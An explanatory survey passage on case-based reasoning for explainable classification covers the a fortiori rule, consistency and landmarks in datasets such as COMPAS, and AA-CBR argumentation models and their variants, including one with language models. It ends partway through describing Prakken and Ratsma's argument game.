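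The facts alone can't resolve this, so Di Florio and colleagues add to each case which court decided it and when. They also define a separate relation specifying which courts bind which others, modelled on the civil courts of England and Wales. Suppose the High Court has to decide Case 3, and the Supreme Court decided Case 1. If a County Court decided Case 2, that decision doesn't bind the High Court, so the plaintiff wins based on Case 1. If the Supreme Court decided Case 2 after Case 1, the defendant wins, because the Supreme Court isn't bound by its own decisions in this model and its later ruling overrules the earlier one.

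This solution doesn't work well for most training data. Records of telephone customers have no ranks, and even if they have dates, the record of a customer who left in June doesn't overrule the record of one who stayed in May.

### The rule for dimensions

With dimensions, F is at least as strong as G for outcome o if it is at least as strong on each dimension separately:

G ≤ₒ F if and only if G(d) ≤ₒ F(d) for every dimension d.

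Here F(d) is the value of F on dimension d. The definitions of forcing and consistency stay the same, and a relevant difference is now a dimension on which the new case is weaker than the precedent.

Van Woerkom and colleagues illustrate this with judgements about whether a convicted person is likely to reoffend. They assume that youth and prior offences both point towards high risk. If someone aged 30 with five prior offences counts as high-risk, then so must someone aged 24 with ten. Their small case base has six precedents:

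| Age | Prior offences | Judged risk |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | low |
| 35 | 5 | low |
| 45 | 4 | low |
| 30 | 2 | high |
| 35 | 7 | high |
| 40 | 3 | high |

The 35-year-old with five offences is younger than the 40-year-old with three and has more offences, but received the lower rating. These are the only two of the six cases that conflict, so the *consistency percentage*, the share of cases that don't conflict with any other, is 67%.

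The precedents force neither outcome for a 45-year-old with seven prior offences, because no high-risk precedent is that old and no low-risk precedent has that many offences. If ages and offences have no upper limit, adding precedents cannot settle every case, because someone could always be older than all the high-risk precedents and have more offences than all the low-risk ones.

### Where the tendencies come from

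Applying the rule to a data set requires a tendency for each feature. Where Prakken and Ratsma took the tendencies from correlations, van Woerkom and colleagues prefer *logistic regression*, which estimates the probability of outcome 1 as

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ)).

The xᵢ are the features and the βᵢ are coefficients fitted to the data. A positive coefficient means higher values of the feature favour outcome 1, and a negative one means they favour outcome 0. Unlike a correlation, which covers one feature at a time, the regression fits all the coefficients together.

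Correlation also works badly for features with several categories, because the size of a category affects its rank. In data on convicted people in Florida, 0.4 per cent are Asian and 34 per cent are Caucasian. If half of all the people reoffended, the correlation for Asians could not go beyond about ±0.06, even if none of them reoffended, while the correlation for Caucasians could reach about ±0.72. Van Woerkom and colleagues found that the correlation method ranked Caucasians as the group least prone to reoffend and placed Asians a little over halfway up the order. Asians actually had the lowest reoffending rate of any group, at 28 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for Caucasians.

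The model assumes that each feature has a single tendency, whatever the values of the other features. Both methods will assign a tendency to any feature, even one that violates this assumption. Blood pressure violates it even when considered alone. Take three patients with readings of 80, 120 and 190, of whom the first and last are ill and the middle one is healthy. If higher readings favour illness, the ill patient at 80 forces the outcome "ill" for the healthy one at 120. If lower readings favour illness, the patient at 190 does the same. Someone who knows medicine can fix this by replacing the reading with its distance from a normal value, which has a single tendency.

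Two features can also fail together. Let one feature record whether a bolt is metric and the other whether a nut is metric, and let the outcome be 1 if they fit. The four possible cases are

(0, 0) → 1, (1, 1) → 1, (0, 1) → 0, (1, 0) → 0.

No choice of tendencies makes this case base consistent. Under any choice, one of the four cases is the strongest for outcome 1, and the case with both features reversed is the weakest. Reversing both features doesn't change whether they agree, so these two cases have the same outcome. If that outcome is 1, the weakest case for 1 received it, so a fortiori all four should have outcome 1, but the other two have outcome 0. If it is 0, the strongest case for 1 received 0, so all four should have outcome 0, but the other two have outcome 1. Either way, three of the four cases conflict with at least one other.

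Each of the two features has exactly zero correlation with the outcome, although together they determine it.

The same pattern occurs in a fictional welfare benefit that Bench-Capon created in 1993 to test neural networks. The benefit helps pensioners visit a spouse in hospital. The hospital must be less than 50 units away if the spouse is an in-patient, and at least 50 units away if the spouse is an out-patient. A long distance therefore helps some applicants and rules out others. In nearly 100,000 generated cases, distance had a correlation of 0.001 with the outcome and a regression coefficient of −0.01. So the two methods gave distance opposite tendencies, more or less by chance, and this changed the consistency percentage from 71.1 to 48.5.

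A version of the data with only sex, age, type of patient and distance did worse than its overall consistency of about two thirds suggests, because a single refused application counted as at least as strong as every successful one and so contradicted all of them. When van Woerkom and colleagues instead removed sex, type of patient and distance from the full data and decided the cases by the remaining conditions, consistency rose to 100 per cent.

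### Landmarks and consistency in nine data sets

These figures come from a 2024 study by van Woerkom and colleagues, which also forms part of an October 2025 doctoral thesis. The researchers translated the result model into logical formulas and checked the case bases with Z3, a program that determines whether such formulas can be true.

They also introduced the notion of a *landmark*, a precedent whose outcome no other precedent in the case base forces. If a case base forces an outcome, one of its landmarks forces it too, because any other precedent can be traced back to a landmark that is at least as hard to decide for the same outcome. A user who wants to know which outcomes thousands of cases force may need to read only a few dozen landmarks.

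| Data | Cases | Landmarks (correlation) | Consistent (correlation) | Landmarks (regression) | Consistent (regression) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms, edible or poisonous | 8,124 | 23 | 98.8% | 23 | 100% |
| University admissions | 500 | 41 | 80.2% | 90 | 91.2% |
| Telephone customers | 7,010 | 1,259 | 59.2% | 6,009 | 95.6% |
| Reoffending, six features | 5,873 | 88 | 8.1% | 88 | 8.1% |
| Reoffending, age and prior offences only | 1,342 | 12 | 4.2% | 12 | 4.2% |
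| Reoffending, relabelled by a rule | 907 | 6 | 100% | 6 | 100% |
| Dutch tort law | 1,024 | 18 | 98.6% | 18 | 98.6% |
| Welfare benefit | 99,988 | 634 | 71.1% | 462 | 48.5% |
| Welfare benefit, four features | 32,876 | 10 | 67.3% | 5 | 66% |

Van Woerkom and colleagues take the higher percentages for admissions and telephone customers as a sign that regression is the better source of tendencies. For the telephone customers, the number of landmarks is evidence against this. With regression, 6,009 of the 7,010 customers are landmarks, so other customers force the correct outcome for only 14 per cent. With correlation, they do so for 82 per cent, though they often force the wrong outcome too.

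Regression seems to have removed most of the conflicts by making customers hard to compare. This is probably because it can give opposite tendencies to features that rise together, such as length of membership and total costs, so that hardly any customer is stronger than another on both. If no two customers were comparable, the case base would be perfectly consistent but would not force an outcome for any new customer. A consistency percentage is therefore informative only alongside the share of cases whose outcome the precedents force.

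The mushroom dataset does well on both counts, since 23 landmark cases force the correct outcome for all the others. However, its specimens are hypothetical, and the telephone and admissions data also appear to be at least partly synthetic.

### COMPAS and the people who reoffended

The data on reoffending describe real people scored in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. The scores come from COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial program that agencies across the United States have used to rate a person's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Its developer, Northpointe, now called Equivant, keeps the details secret. The news organisation ProPublica published the data in 2016, when it alleged that the program discriminated by race. The developer rejected the allegation, and other researchers found problems in ProPublica's analysis.

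Van Woerkom and colleagues first used whether someone actually reoffended within two years as the outcome, instead of the program's scores. The six features were age, sex, prior offences, days in jail, days in custody, and whether the charge was a felony or a misdemeanour. Only 473 of the 5,873 cases were consistent.

Two landmarks caused much of the inconsistency. One was a 49-year-old woman with a misdemeanour charge, no prior offences and no days in jail, who reoffended. Almost everyone in the data looks like a greater risk than she did, so her case forces the outcome "will reoffend" for 4,996 people, of whom 2,296 did not reoffend. The other was a 23-year-old man with a felony charge, 11 prior offences and 70 days in jail, who did not reoffend. His case forces "will not reoffend" for 4,036 people, of whom 1,765 did reoffend.

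Age and prior offences may therefore still be useful for prediction despite the figure of 8.1 per cent. The figure reflects exceptions in the data, and under the a fortiori rule one exception can contradict thousands of ordinary cases. Peters, Bex and Prakken later reduced the influence of such exceptions by weighing how well other cases support each precedent.

Van Woerkom and colleagues have a more basic explanation for the poor fit. Reoffending is something people do, and it sets no precedent. When an elderly woman with a clean record commits a second offence, nobody after her has to do the same. A judgement about someone's *risk* of reoffending can set a precedent, since an assessor who rates one person as high-risk ought to give the same rating to anyone who is worse on every count.

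To test this explanation, they kept only age and prior offences and replaced the real outcomes with the verdicts of a short rule that other researchers had extracted from the same data. The rule predicts that a person will reoffend if he or she

- is between 18 and 20 years old,
- is between 21 and 23 and has two or three prior offences, or
- has more than three prior offences.

For everyone else it predicts "no". The relabelled cases were 100 per cent consistent, as they had to be, because under this rule being younger or having more offences never turns a "yes" into a "no". The experiment therefore doesn't show that human assessors are consistent. It does show how compactly the precedents can represent a suitable rule. Six landmarks remained:

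| Age | Prior offences | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 1 | no |
| 24 | 3 | no |
| 20 | 0 | yes |
| 23 | 2 | yes |
| 68 | 4 | yes |
| 75 | 5 | yes |

The first two landmarks reproduce every "no" that the rule can give. The other four never force a wrong "yes", but they don't cover everyone. For example, an 80-year-old with ten prior offences remains undetermined because no "yes" precedent is that old.

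### Which data suit the rule

Van Woerkom and colleagues conclude that the outcomes in suitable data should come from the kind of process that follows precedent. They also interpret the consistency percentage as a measure of *linear separability*, the degree to which a straight line, or a flat surface when there are more features, can divide the cases with one outcome from those with the other.

Linear separability is enough for consistency, if the tendencies match the slope of the line, but it isn't necessary. The relabelled data are perfectly consistent, and no straight line separates them. Such a line would give each person a score of w × offences − v × age, and predict "yes" above some threshold. Four comparisons are enough to rule it out:

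1. A 20-year-old with no offences is a "yes" and a 49-year-old with none is a "no", so v must be positive.
2. A 20-year-old with no offences is a "yes" and a 21-year-old with one is a "no", so one year must count for more than one offence: v > w.
3. A 68-year-old with four offences is a "yes" and a 24-year-old with three is a "no", so one offence must count for more than 44 years: w > 44v.
4. No positive v satisfies both v > w and w > 44v.

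What the rule requires is that each feature keep its direction throughout. How steeply the outcome depends on the feature may vary.

The data on Dutch tort law come close to meeting this condition. They list every combination of ten yes-or-no features and whether the law requires someone to repair the damage. Most of the features always favour the same outcome, but breach of a statutory duty can help or hurt a claim. It can make an act wrongful, but it also adds a requirement that the statute was meant to prevent that kind of damage. This feature accounts for all the inconsistency, which affects 14 of the 1,024 cases.

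A classifier's predictions can obey the rule even when the outcomes it learned from do not. In logistic regression, for example, if every feature of one person favours outcome 1 at least as strongly as the same feature of another person, the first person's weighted sum is at least as high, and so is their predicted probability. Van Woerkom and colleagues prove that this holds for all *generalised linear models*, which compute a weighted sum and then pass it through a function that never reverses direction.

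Equivant has said that regression models produce the COMPAS risk scores, which suggests that the scores should be highly consistent. In *A case-based-reasoning analysis of the COMPAS dataset*, Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024) tested the scores against an extended version of the rule, under which a person who is worse on every count may not receive a lower score. They found very low consistency and attribute it to missing information, because COMPAS uses questionnaire answers that the public data only partly contain. Two people who look alike in the data may have given quite different answers.

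Other researchers have argued that COMPAS scores depend nonlinearly on age. That alone would not break the rule, as long as the risk score never rises with age. With some inputs missing, the test can't establish whether COMPAS is a linear model or whether it treats people inconsistently. A conflict between two predictions counts against a classifier only if the case descriptions include everything the classifier used.

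## AA-CBR: past cases that attack one another

Under the a fortiori rule, the precedents c1 and c2 leave F1 undetermined, but a classifier has to return an outcome for every case. AA-CBR (abstract argumentation for case-based reasoning) does so by adding a default outcome and treating past cases as arguments that attack one another. *Explanation for Case-Based Reasoning via Abstract Argumentation* (Čyras, Satoh and Toni, 2016) describes how the model reaches and explains an outcome.

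AA-CBR predicts the outcome through the argument itself rather than defending the output of a separate classifier, so the debate a user sees comes from the same calculation as the prediction.

### How the cases attack

A case in AA-CBR is a set of features together with one of two outcomes, + or −. The user chooses a default outcome *d*, the answer given when nothing is known about a case. The framework's arguments are the past cases, a *default case* (∅, *d*) with no features, and the new case (N, ?).

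A past case with features X attacks a past case or default case with features Y if

1. the two have different outcomes,
2. X contains every feature in Y and at least one more (Y ⊊ X), and
3. no past case Z with the same outcome as X lies between them (Y ⊊ Z ⊊ X).

An attacker is therefore an exception to the case it attacks. The third condition lets only the least specific exceptions attack directly.

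The new case attacks every past case that has a feature the new case lacks. Nothing attacks the new case, so AA-CBR rejects these past cases as irrelevant. It then computes the grounded extension, the set of arguments that Dung's cautious listener accepts. AA-CBR predicts *d* if the default case is in this set, and the other outcome if it is not.

Čyras and colleagues give the example of Bob, who wants to let his spare room for £800 to £900 a month and asks whether that is reasonable. His default outcome is +, meaning the rent falls in this range.

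| Case | Features | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| default | none | + |
| S | small | − |
| SE | small, en-suite bathroom | + |
| SO | small, open-plan flat | + |
| Bob's room | small, en-suite bathroom, open-plan flat, gym in the building | ? |

S attacks the default case, and SE and SO both attack S. Bob's room has all the features of every past case, so it attacks none of them. Bob's room, SE and SO have no attackers, so they enter the grounded extension first. SE and SO defend the default case against S, its only attacker, so the default case enters next and the prediction is +.

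We now add a fourth past case, SEO, a small en-suite room in an open-plan flat whose rent fell outside the range. SEO attacks both SE and SO. It doesn't attack the default case, because S lies between the two and has the same outcome as SEO. Nothing attacks SEO, so it enters the grounded extension and defends S. S is then accepted, which rules out the default case and changes the prediction to −.

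A fifth case, identical to SEO except that it is next to a motorway and has outcome +, makes no difference. It attacks SEO, but Bob's room attacks the fifth case because the room is not next to a motorway.

The gym doesn't matter either, because no past case has one. AA-CBR disqualifies a past case that has any feature the new case lacks, but it ignores a feature that only the new case has until a past case makes that feature an exception.

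### The dispute tree

The explanation of a prediction is a *dispute tree*. It is built like the winning strategies described earlier and opens with the default case, but the proponent may run out of replies. For Bob's first three past cases, one possible tree is

- Proponent: the default case, +
- Opponent: S, −
- Proponent: SE, +

Another tree uses SO instead of SE. Either way the proponent has answered every objection.

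After the addition of SEO, the same debate continues for one more move:

- Proponent: the default case, +
- Opponent: S, −
- Proponent: SE, +
- Opponent: SEO, −

The proponent has no reply and loses the debate, and this lost debate is the explanation for the outcome −. It gives Bob a reason to reconsider his price, but he can't learn from it whether to raise or lower the rent, because − covers rents below £800 as well as rents above £900.

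A lost debate can sometimes show what would change the prediction. Suppose Alice wants more than £900 for a small en-suite room. In the past, an en-suite room failed to reach that rent, but a small en-suite room with high-speed internet did. In the tree, the proponent replies to the first case by citing the second, and the opponent defeats this reply by pointing out that Alice's room has no high-speed internet. If she installs it, the reply stands and the prediction changes.

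Showing only one line of argument can mislead when there are several. *Constructing and Explaining Case Models*, by Fungwacharakorn, Satoh and Verheij, gives the example of a delivery company that by default pays no penalty. It has to pay if goods were delayed or damaged, but damage doesn't count if the goods were fungible (interchangeable with others of their kind) and the company replaced them. In a new case, fungible goods arrived late and damaged, and the company replaced them. If the opponent cites the damage, the proponent can answer with the replacement. But the opponent can also cite the delay, and the proponent has no answer to that, so the company pays. The paper draws the two lines of argument as separate trees, and anyone who saw only the one about the damage would think the company owed nothing.

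A tree may also leave out the most similar past case. If SEO had received the outcome +, it would have been the closest match to Bob's room but would not have appeared in any tree, because SE, with the same outcome and fewer features, would have attacked S instead.

The attacks can be rewritten as rules with exceptions. With the three original past cases, Bob's rent is in range unless the room is small, and smallness doesn't matter if the room is en-suite or the flat is open-plan. In *Explanatory predictions with artificial neural networks and argumentation*, Cocarascu, Čyras and Toni (2018) give a procedure for extracting such rules and prove that they always make the same predictions as the debate.

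### F1 under both defaults

To run AA-CBR on the trade secrets cases, treat each factor as a feature and ignore which side it favours:

- c1, which the plaintiff won: deception, security measures, information obtainable elsewhere, disclosure to outsiders
- c2, which the defendant won: bribery, information obtainable elsewhere, disclosure to outsiders
- F1, undecided: bribery, security measures, reverse-engineerable product, disclosure to outsiders

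Neither c1 nor c2 contains all the features of the other, so they don't attack each other. F1 attacks both because its information is not available elsewhere.

If the default is that the defendant wins, c1 attacks the default case and the tree is

- Proponent: the defendant wins by default.
- Opponent: the plaintiff won c1.
- Proponent: F1 involved no deception, and its information is not obtainable elsewhere, so c1 is irrelevant.

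If the default is that the plaintiff wins, c2 attacks it instead:

- Proponent: the plaintiff wins by default.
- Opponent: the defendant won c2.
- Proponent: the information in F1 is not obtainable elsewhere, so c2 is irrelevant.

The proponent wins both times, and the two predictions are opposite. Each tree correctly explains what AA-CBR did, but the precedents did not influence the result.

The default outcome doesn't always affect the prediction. A past case is *nearest* to the new case if the new case has all its features and no other such past case contains those features and more. Čyras and colleagues prove that if there is exactly one nearest case, AA-CBR predicts its outcome under either default. F1 has no nearest case, so AA-CBR predicts the default. If there are several nearest cases and they disagree, AA-CBR can predict the opposite of the default. Take the past cases ({A}, +)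 and ({B}, −) and a new case {A, B, C}. Neither past case attacks the other. With − as the default, the case with A defeats it and the prediction is +. With + as the default, the case with B defeats it and the prediction is −.

A more serious problem is that AA-CBR rejects c1 partly because F1 lacks a fact that would have helped the defendant. Under the a fortiori rule, the absence of that fact is no reason to reject c1.

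AA-CBR can even break that rule. As shown earlier, c1 forces a win for the plaintiff in a case whose only factors are deception, security measures and information obtainable elsewhere. AA-CBR discards c1 because the new case involved no disclosure to outsiders. If the defendant is the default winner, it then predicts a win for the defendant.

Paulino-Passos and Toni (2021), in *Monotonicity and Noise-Tolerance in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation (with Appendix)*, fix this by turning each precedent into several cases, which combine all the winner's factors with every selection of the loser's. Since c1 has two factors for the defendant, it becomes four cases, the smallest containing only deception and security measures. This smallest case is relevant to the three-factor case and nothing attacks it, so the plaintiff now wins under either default. F1 still follows the default,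 because every version of c1 includes deception and every version of c2 includes information obtainable elsewhere.

The repair turns a precedent with ten factors for the losing side into 1,024 cases, and Paulino-Passos and Toni acknowledge that it does not scale. Prakken and Ratsma's game avoids this expansion by using the tendencies directly to compare two cases.

### What a new decision does to other predictions

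Reasoning is *non-monotonic* if new information can overturn an earlier conclusion. Paulino-Passos and Toni illustrate this with a simplified criminal law whose default outcome is "not guilty". The only precedent is a homicide with the outcome "guilty". A new defendant killed someone in self-defence, and AA-CBR predicts "guilty" because no past case treats self-defence as an exception. If the court acquits him, his case joins the case base, and AA-CBR then predicts "not guilty" for later defendants who killed in self-defence.

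Most people would want a legal system to learn from an acquittal in this way. It's harder to accept that a decision the model had already predicted should change its prediction for someone else. A model that rules this out is *cautiously monotonic*, and Paulino-Passos and Toni prove that AA-CBR is not. Their counterexample has four precedents:

| Features | Outcome |
|---|---|
| homicide | guilty |
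| homicide, self-defence | not guilty |
| defamation | guilty |
| defamation, true allegation | not guilty |

One defendant killed in self-defence and also defamed someone. The prediction is "guilty" because nothing excuses the defamation. Another defendant did the same, but his allegation was true. The prediction is "not guilty" because both of his acts have an excuse.

Suppose the court now convicts the first defendant, as predicted. His case contains homicide, self-defence and defamation, so it attacks the precedent that excused homicide in self-defence. With that precedent defeated, the homicide counts against the second defendant again, and the prediction for him changes to "guilty". He would have gone free if the court had heard his case first. This happens partly because the outcome "guilty" doesn't record which crime the conviction was for, so a conviction for defamation can defeat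 an excuse for homicide.

The same thing can happen with real precedents. Paulino-Passos and Toni used 32 US trade secrets cases and invented two new ones, identical except that one had an additional factor for the defendant. AA-CBR predicted a win for the plaintiff in the case without that factor and for the defendant in the case with it. After the case without the factor was added to the precedents with its predicted outcome, AA-CBR predicted a win for the plaintiff in the other case too. A lawyer representing both plaintiffs could therefore win both cases by having the one without the factor heard first, without offering any new reason.

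Their solution, cAA-CBR, admits only surprising past cases. It starts with the default case and works from the least specific past cases to the most specific. At each level, it predicts each case's outcome from the cases admitted so far and adds the case only if the prediction is wrong. In the criminal example, it admits all four precedents but not the first defendant's conviction, which they already predict. The second defendant is then not guilty whatever the order of the trials. Paulino-Passos and Toni prove that cAA-CBR is cautiously monotonic in general, so adding its own predictions to the case base never changes what it predicts.

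The procedure also handles *noise*, meaning past cases with the same features but opposite outcomes. Suppose two homicides have the same recorded features, but one ended in a conviction and the other in an acquittal. In AA-CBR, the two cases attack each other and neither enters the grounded extension. The default case can't enter either, because no accepted argument defends it against the conviction. AA-CBR therefore predicts "guilty" without having accepted any case with that outcome. cAA-CBR keeps only the conviction, because the default already predicts the acquittal. It also predicts "guilty", but on the basis of an accepted precedent.

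This kind of tolerance does not make the model robust to mistakes in the data. A case base is a set, so identical records count once. If 99 identical homicide cases ended in acquittal and a clerk mistakenly recorded a hundredth as a conviction, cAA-CBR would keep the conviction and discard the acquittals. Paulino-Passos and Toni did not test whether the cautious version predicts better than the original.

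### Past cases that support one another

Some past cases in AA-CBR, called *spikes*, never affect a prediction because no chain of attacks leads from them to the default case. The cautious version of AA-CBR leaves them out. *Supported Abstract Argumentation for Case-Based Reasoning* (Gould, de Olim Gaul and Toni, 2025) brings them into the debate by letting cases with the same outcome support one another.

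Their example is about diets, with "unhealthy" as the default:

| Case | Features | Diet |
|---|---|---|
| default | none | unhealthy |
| patient 1 | five fruits a day | healthy |
| patient 2 | five fruits a day, too many calories | unhealthy |
| patient 3 | five fruits a day, too many calories, plenty of water | healthy |
| patient 4 | five fruits a day, too many calories, frequent high-fat food | unhealthy |

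A new patient has all four features. In ordinary AA-CBR, patient 3 defeats patient 2, so patient 1 defeats the default and the prediction is "healthy". Patient 4 is a spike because it attacks no other case. It could only attack patient 1, but patient 2 lies between them and has the same outcome as patient 4.

In the new version, patient 4 supports patient 2. Since patient 2 attacks patient 1, patient 4's support counts as an attack on patient 1. Nothing defeats patient 4, so patient 1 is defeated, the default is accepted and the prediction becomes "unhealthy".

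Gould and colleagues prove that, with supports, every past case has a path to the default case, provided that the default has the fewest features. They consider the new prediction better because more of the evidence favours it. But two of the four patients had healthy diets and two had unhealthy ones, so this is true only if the default counts as evidence. The paper contains no test of whether supports improve accuracy.

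### Mushrooms, faces and reviews

Cocarascu, Čyras and Toni tested AA-CBR as a classifier on the mushroom data, which describe each specimen by 22 attributes such as colour. Turning each possible value into a yes-or-no feature gives 126 features. With so many, most past cases would be irrelevant because they would have at least one feature that the new case lacks.

The researchers therefore trained an *autoencoder*, a neural network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrower layer. They ranked the features by the weights the network gave them and kept the top 22. AA-CBR then predicted whether a mushroom was edible, with "edible" as the default. The table gives the average F-score on the mushrooms left out of training. The F-score combines precision and recall and is at most 1.

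| Training examples | AA-CBR | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.954 | 0.826 | 0.750 |
| 6,000 | 0.976 | 0.762 | 0.610 |

AA-CBR did much better than the other two methods, but the comparison looks unreliable. Both of the others got worse with more training examples, which suggests that something other than a lack of data limited them. In a separate test using five-fold cross-validation, AA-CBR scored 0.958 and the neural network 0.878.

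The tree shows how the debate went, given the 22 features, but not why the autoencoder dropped the other 104. An autoencoder learns without seeing the outcomes, so it could rank a feature low even if that feature was a good sign of poison.

Cocarascu, Stylianou and colleagues, in *Data-Empowered Argumentation for Dialectically Explainable Predictions*, report the same mushroom results and add that they chose "edible" as the default because it gave the best performance. A forager would probably prefer the other one. They also extended the tests to pictures and text, where AA-CBR was closer to its rivals:

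- On about 110,000 photographs of celebrities with hand-labelled attributes, AA-CBR distinguished men from women with 89 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent for a decision tree. The default case was not empty here: it held that someone wearing lipstick is female.
- On about 2,200 labelled photographs of people and other things, it recognised people with 94 per cent accuracy, compared with 99 per cent for the tree.
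- On short sentences from film and product reviews, its best F-scores for telling praise from criticism were 0.738 and 0.798, compared with 0.725 and 0.770 for trees with the same settings. For these it used an ordering of cases that took the importance of each word into account.

The original AA-CBR treats all features equally, so its results depend heavily on which features it receives. *Preference-Based Abstract Argumentation for Case-Based Reasoning (with Appendix)* (2024) lets users specify preferences among features. *Technical Report on the Learning of Case Relevance in Case-Based Reasoning* (2023) takes the features from the splits of a decision tree, which turn quantities such as age and capital into yes-or-no conditions.

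### Images split into objects

People had labelled the attributes in the celebrity photographs. *Object-Centric Case-Based Reasoning via Argumentation* (de Olim Gaul, Gould and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a neural network to find the features in an image. The network splits the image into objects and predicts the shape, size, colour and material of each. AA-CBR then builds arguments from images represented as sets of objects, such as "a large cube and a large cylinder".

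The researchers had to adapt AA-CBR in several ways. Since an image may contain two identical cubes, they added an ordering that counts objects, under which one image is an exception to another if it has at least as many objects of every kind and more of at least one. For more than two classes, they chained several models, each of which separates one class from the rest. They also grouped similar training images and used the centre of each group as a past case, to reduce noise and keep the debates manageable. The largest model still had more than 900 cases, and the "precedents" in its trees were group centres rather than actual images.

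They tested the system on artificial scenes whose training and validation images contain a misleading pattern. For example, all large cubes in one class are grey, although the class rule doesn't mention colour. In the test images the cubes can be any colour, so a model that learned to rely on grey will fail. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Three classes, validation | Three classes, test | Six classes, validation | Six classes, test |
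|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, a standard image network | 59.0 | 48.7 | 31.0 | 29.4 |
| Object finder with an ordinary neural network | 55.0 | 53.0 | 62.9 | 58.3 |
| Object finder with learned argumentation rules | 66.9 | 68.8 | 15.6 | 15.8 |
| Object finder with AA-CBR | 75.6 | 75.1 | 62.2 | 62.9 |
| NS-CL, object finder with a transformer | 98.9 | 82.4 | 96.0 | 91.3 |

AA-CBR's accuracy barely fell between validation and test, which de Olim Gaul and colleagues take as evidence that it learned more general rules. NS-CL's accuracy fell further but was still higher on both test sets. Stability is a limited advantage when AA-CBR gets 63 per cent right and NS-CL gets 91. The search for the best settings could also switch supports on or off for each model in the chain, so these figures don't isolate the effect of supports.

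### Cases in plain text

All these versions need a list of features for every past case. *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* (Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues, December 2025) tries to remove that requirement. Only the new case has a list of factors, and each past case is a plain description assigned to its own language model. The model judges whether the new case's factors cover everything in the description. If they do, the past case is relevant, and the model identifies which of those factors the past case contains. Ordinary AA-CBR then runs on the results. This also keeps the text of the past cases private, since each model passes on only factors that the new case has.

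The experiment used invented credit card applications with ten possible factors, such as a limited credit history or a good relationship with the bank. Each of 50 test sets had ten past cases, with largely random outcomes, and five new cases with six to ten factors. A prediction counted as correct if it matched AA-CBR's prediction from the true factors. For comparison, the researchers also put all the cases into a single prompt, with or without instructions to argue as in a dispute tree. Each cell in the table below gives GPT-4o's percentage of correct predictions, first with "reject" as the default and then with "approve".

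| Factors in the new case | Separate models with AA-CBR | Single prompt | Single prompt with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24 / 46 | 54 / 60 | 64 / 54 |
| 7 | 42 / 48 | 56 / 76 | 66 / 64 |
| 8 | 74 / 66 | 46 / 62 | 52 / 48 |
| 9 | 84 / 84 | 36 / 60 | 22 / 30 |
| 10 | 98 / 96 | 18 / 80 | 28 / 44 |

A smaller model, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, showed much the same pattern. Fungwacharakorn and colleagues conclude that formal reasoning becomes more important as the number of factors grows. With single prompts, the models sometimes just counted the factors for and against, even when instructed not to.

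However, the test also becomes easier for the new method as factors are added. A new case with all ten factors covers every past case, so "relevant" is always the right answer. With eight factors, about a quarter of past cases are relevant, and with six only about one in sixteen. The researchers found that the models were biased towards judging cases relevant, which causes no errors when the new case has all ten factors but many when it has only six.

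With six factors, GPT-4o with AA-CBR probably did worse than a program that always answers with the default. If each of ten past cases has a one in sixteen chance of being relevant, the chance that none is relevant is (15/16)¹⁰, or about 52 per cent. The default is correct whenever no past case is relevant, so such a program should be right more than half the time. GPT-4o with AA-CBR was right 24 or 46 per cent of the time, depending on the default.

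Even when a past case was relevant, the models listed its factors correctly only about 80 per cent of the time. Both models are well behind current ones, which may judge relevance better. But AA-CBR cannot detect such errors. If a model overlooks the factor that makes a past case irrelevant, AA-CBR includes the case in the debate, and the resulting dispute tree looks as sound as a correct one.

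## The a fortiori game of Prakken and Ratsma, move by move

Prakken and Ratsma's game, unlike AA-CBR, starts with a classifier's prediction, which the proponent has to defend whether or not it is correct. Peters and colleagues named the method a fortiori case-based argumentation (AF-CBA) in 2023.

A program that plays the game takes the labelled training data, the tendencies and the focus case with its predicted outcome, and returns a winning strategy for the proponent. Prakken and Ratsma intend this strategy to show the user whether the precedents force the predicted outcome and, if they don't, what the user would have to accept for them to force it.

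Prakken and Ratsma's running example is the trade secrets case F1. Suppose a classifier has predicted a win for the plaintiff. The precedents c1 and c2 force neither outcome in F1, so the proponent has to argue.

### Citable and best precedents

Let pro(c) be the factors in a case c that favour the outcome c received, and con(c) the factors that favour the other outcome. For the focus case, the predicted outcome replaces the received one.

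| Case | Outcome | pro | con |
|---|---|---|---|
| c1 | plaintiff won | deception, security measures | obtainable elsewhere, disclosure |
| c2 | defendant won | obtainable elsewhere, disclosure | bribery |
| F1 | plaintiff predicted | bribery, security measures | reverse-engineerable, disclosure |

If a precedent c has the same outcome as the focus case f, the relevant differences between them are

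D(c, f) = (pro(c) ∖ pro(f)) ∪ (con(f) ∖ con(c)),

where the sign ∖ removes from the first set whatever is also in the second. D(c1, F1) therefore contains deception and the reverse-engineerable product.

A precedent is *citable* if it has the predicted outcome and shares with the focus case at least one factor favouring that outcome. The proponent can cite c1 because both plaintiffs took security measures. If a bribed employee were the only factor in the new plaintiff's favour, c1 would not be citable.

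Read literally, the game's definition requires every case in the case base to be citable. This would exclude all counterexamples, because they have the opposite outcome. The game makes sense only if a counterexample needs to share with the focus case a factor that favours the counterexample's own outcome. The opponent can then cite c2, because both c2 and F1 involved disclosure to outsiders.

The proponent must open by citing a *best precedent*. A citable case c is a best precedent if no other case with the predicted outcome has a set of relevant differences that is a proper subset of D(c, f), the relevant differences between c and the new case f. Prakken and Ratsma illustrate this with letters, which trade secrets factors can replace. Suppose a new plaintiff was deceived but had disclosed her secret. One earlier plaintiff was deceived, had taken security measures, and won despite having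 disclosed her secret. Another was deceived, had taken security measures, and won with no factors against her. The first precedent differs relevantly from the new case only in the security measures. The second has that difference and also lacks the disclosure, so the proponent must cite the first.

Under this definition, a precedent with one relevant difference and a precedent with five can both be best, as long as the one difference isn't among the five. The proponent may then open with either precedent.

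### Distinctions and replies

The opponent can distinguish the cited precedent in two ways. *MissingPro* lists all the factors that helped the winner of the precedent and are missing from the focus case. *NewCon* lists all the factors against the predicted outcome that are new in the focus case. Since each move lists every difference of its kind, the opponent can play each only once against a given citation.

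The proponent has two kinds of reply to each. The "p" or "c" in a reply's name indicates whether the factors used in that reply are pro or con the outcome.

| Reply | Answers | Claim | Effect on the precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
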